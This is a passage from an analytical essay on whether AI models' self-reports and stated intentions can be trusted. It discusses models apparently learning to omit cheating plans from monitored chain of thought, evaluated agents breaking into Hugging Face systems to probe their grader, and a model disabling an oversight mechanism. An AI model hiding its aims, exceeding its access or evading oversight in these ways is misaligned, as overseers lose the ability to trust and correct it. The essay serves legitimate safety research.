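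Petruzella objects that people conveniently treat a model's reports of uncertainty as data, because they are useful, but dismiss its reports of feeling, which might create obligations. He has a point about motives, but there is also a good reason to treat the two differently. Researchers can compare a stated confidence of 70% with how often the model is right. They can likewise compare a stated intention with what the model does, though a stated wish, such as a wish to go on writing essays, is harder to classify.

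Rewarding or penalising an agent for what it writes in its chain of thought can also make that text worse evidence of its intentions. If developers penalise an agent whenever its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat, it may stop cheating or it may stop writing the plan down. Summerfield and colleagues cite evidence that models seemed to have learned to leave their aims out of their chain of thought after researchers monitored it to prevent cheating. Plunkett and colleagues report that many people consider it unsafe, for this reason, to train frontier models directly on their chain of thought.

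### Training on questions with checkable answers

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested a way to train AI systems to report more reliably on whether they have experiences or desires that matter morally. They accepted that existing models' self-reports were no guide to this. Their method was to train models to answer many questions about themselves to which researchers already know the answers, while avoiding rewards that favour one self-description over another. They hoped a model would learn to base its answers on its own states, and would keep doing so when asked about states that nobody can check.

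Perez and Long also proposed ways to test whether this had worked. Researchers would check whether a model's reports stayed the same across contexts and agreed with those of similar models. They would measure how confidently the model made its reports and how consistently it stood by them under pressure. They would also look inside the network for states that corroborated the reports.

The first of these tests, consistency, is easier to pass than it may have looked in 2023. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' self-reports were stable when the questions were repeated, and that different models largely agreed with one another, because they shared a general picture of AI assistants. Consistency therefore shows little, although inconsistent reports would still be a bad sign. The problem with resilience is that some models stick to whatever they have already written. Corroboration from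 inside the network is the strongest test, because a shared picture of assistants would not make a model's words vary with its own activations.

Several teams have since tried the training. *Looking Inward*, which Perez and Long co-wrote, trained models to predict simple properties of their replies. This did not make the models better at most other tests of self-knowledge, or at coordinating with copies of themselves. Plunkett's training generalized further, from preferences that the researchers had instilled to ones the models already had, but both tests concerned the same sort of choice.

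*Strangers to Themselves* reports another obstacle. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour learned to describe what was in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their descriptions were partly out of date.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, found a way round this for some internal states. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are, and it was Anscombe's first example of knowledge without observation. Geiping worked mainly with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. He asked them questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer can't be inferred from the text, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256.

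The correct answer can change whenever training adjusts the weights, so Geiping read it off the network during the same computation used to train the model. This kept the model from learning from an outdated answer. The models learned to answer most types of question, including which next word they had ranked third most likely and what they had answered earlier. They never learned to report what share of the work the leading expert had received. When two experts were so nearly tied that a rounding difference decided between them, the models named one of the two but could not identify which ranked higher.

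This is the clearest demonstration so far that developers can train a model to report internal states that its text does not reveal. It offers less support for the second half of Perez and Long's hope, that such training would improve other statements models make about themselves. The models' honesty and the faithfulness of their reasoning stayed broadly the same. They claimed human attributes, such as having a body, less often, and were slightly better at questions about hypothetical sentences. These are small signs of a wider effect, but nothing yet suggests that it reaches statements of intention.

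Intentions may also be the wrong kind of state for this method. Geiping requires the reported state to exist independently of the report and to stay the same when the model reports it. The choice of expert for "cat" meets both requirements. But if an agent decides by writing "I will delete the test files", the network contains no earlier decision to compare with the statement.

Training could instead reward the agent whenever its later conduct matched what it had announced. The agent could earn that reward by announcing what it was going to do anyway, like Anscombe's detective, or by doing what it had announced, like her shopper. Either would satisfy the programmer, who wants to know whether the files will be there tomorrow. A developer worried about hidden aims would be less satisfied, because an agent can keep every promise it makes and stay silent about the rest of its plans. The agent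 could also learn to promise only what is easy, so the developer would have to choose some of the questions it is asked.

### Reading motives from what agents did

Sometimes people have to judge what an agent intended after it has acted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. It judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand the software that graded their work.

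METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and the way they collaborated. All three can be evidence of motive, but they have different weaknesses. An agent can state an aim outright in its written reasoning, and an aim that appears there unprompted is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Messages between agents are useful because other agents act on them, so misstating the plan would tend to spoil it. Behaviour is the best check on both. For example, an agent that only wants the answers to a test has no reason to keep examining the grader once it has them, but one that wants to know how the grading works does.

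Such a judgement also leaves open why the agents kept trying to understand the scorer. They may have done so to raise their scores, since understanding a scorer normally helps with that, or the search may have simply continued after it stopped serving any purpose. To test this, a researcher could put new agents in a sealed simulation and give them a full account of the scorer before they start. If they then do the assigned work and leave everything else alone, the wish to understand the scorer explains the earlier conduct rather well.

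A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned about judgements of this sort in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They criticise research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals that their developers do not share, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by the Gardners, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her teachers took this for a new compound word, though she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of the gorilla Koko, credited her with more than 1,000 signs. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his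 longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got a treat, and funding for ape-language research collapsed.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on scheming shares several of these faults. It relies on vivid excerpts, often lacks control conditions, describes models in mental terms without justifying them, and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to pursue a goal such as efficient public transport at all costs. When the model then found information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This result may show that the model can act this way, but not that it would do so without being told to pursue its goal at all costs.

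The criticism of anecdotes is sound, and it applies to a single frightening line from a chain of thought as much as to the anecdote about the swan. But the comparison with apes is less damaging to claims about intention than to claims about language. If Terrace's explanation of the 16 signs is right, Nim wasn't forming sentences, but he could still have wanted the orange, and on any ordinary view he plainly did. With language models, nobody doubts the grammar, and the dispute is about whether the models want anything.

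AI researchers also have remedies that Terrace lacked. They can restart an agent a thousand times from the same point, remove the instruction to succeed at all costs, and count how often its behavior changes. They can also give the transcripts to readers who do not know which version they are reading. Summerfield and colleagues want more work of this kind. They say they take the risks seriously and are not dismissing the possibility that AI systems scheme.

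The break-in answers one part of their complaint, since the agents acted on real systems and nobody had to imagine what they might do, but it does not answer the part about motives. An observer can establish that an agent entered a system without knowing why, and an investigator who expects to find an interest in the scorer will notice every line that mentions one. A reader of METR's conclusion would want to know how often the agents' reasoning mentioned the scorer in sessions where they did nothing wrong. If agents under evaluation routinely write about their scorers, such lines are weak evidence of why some of them broke in.
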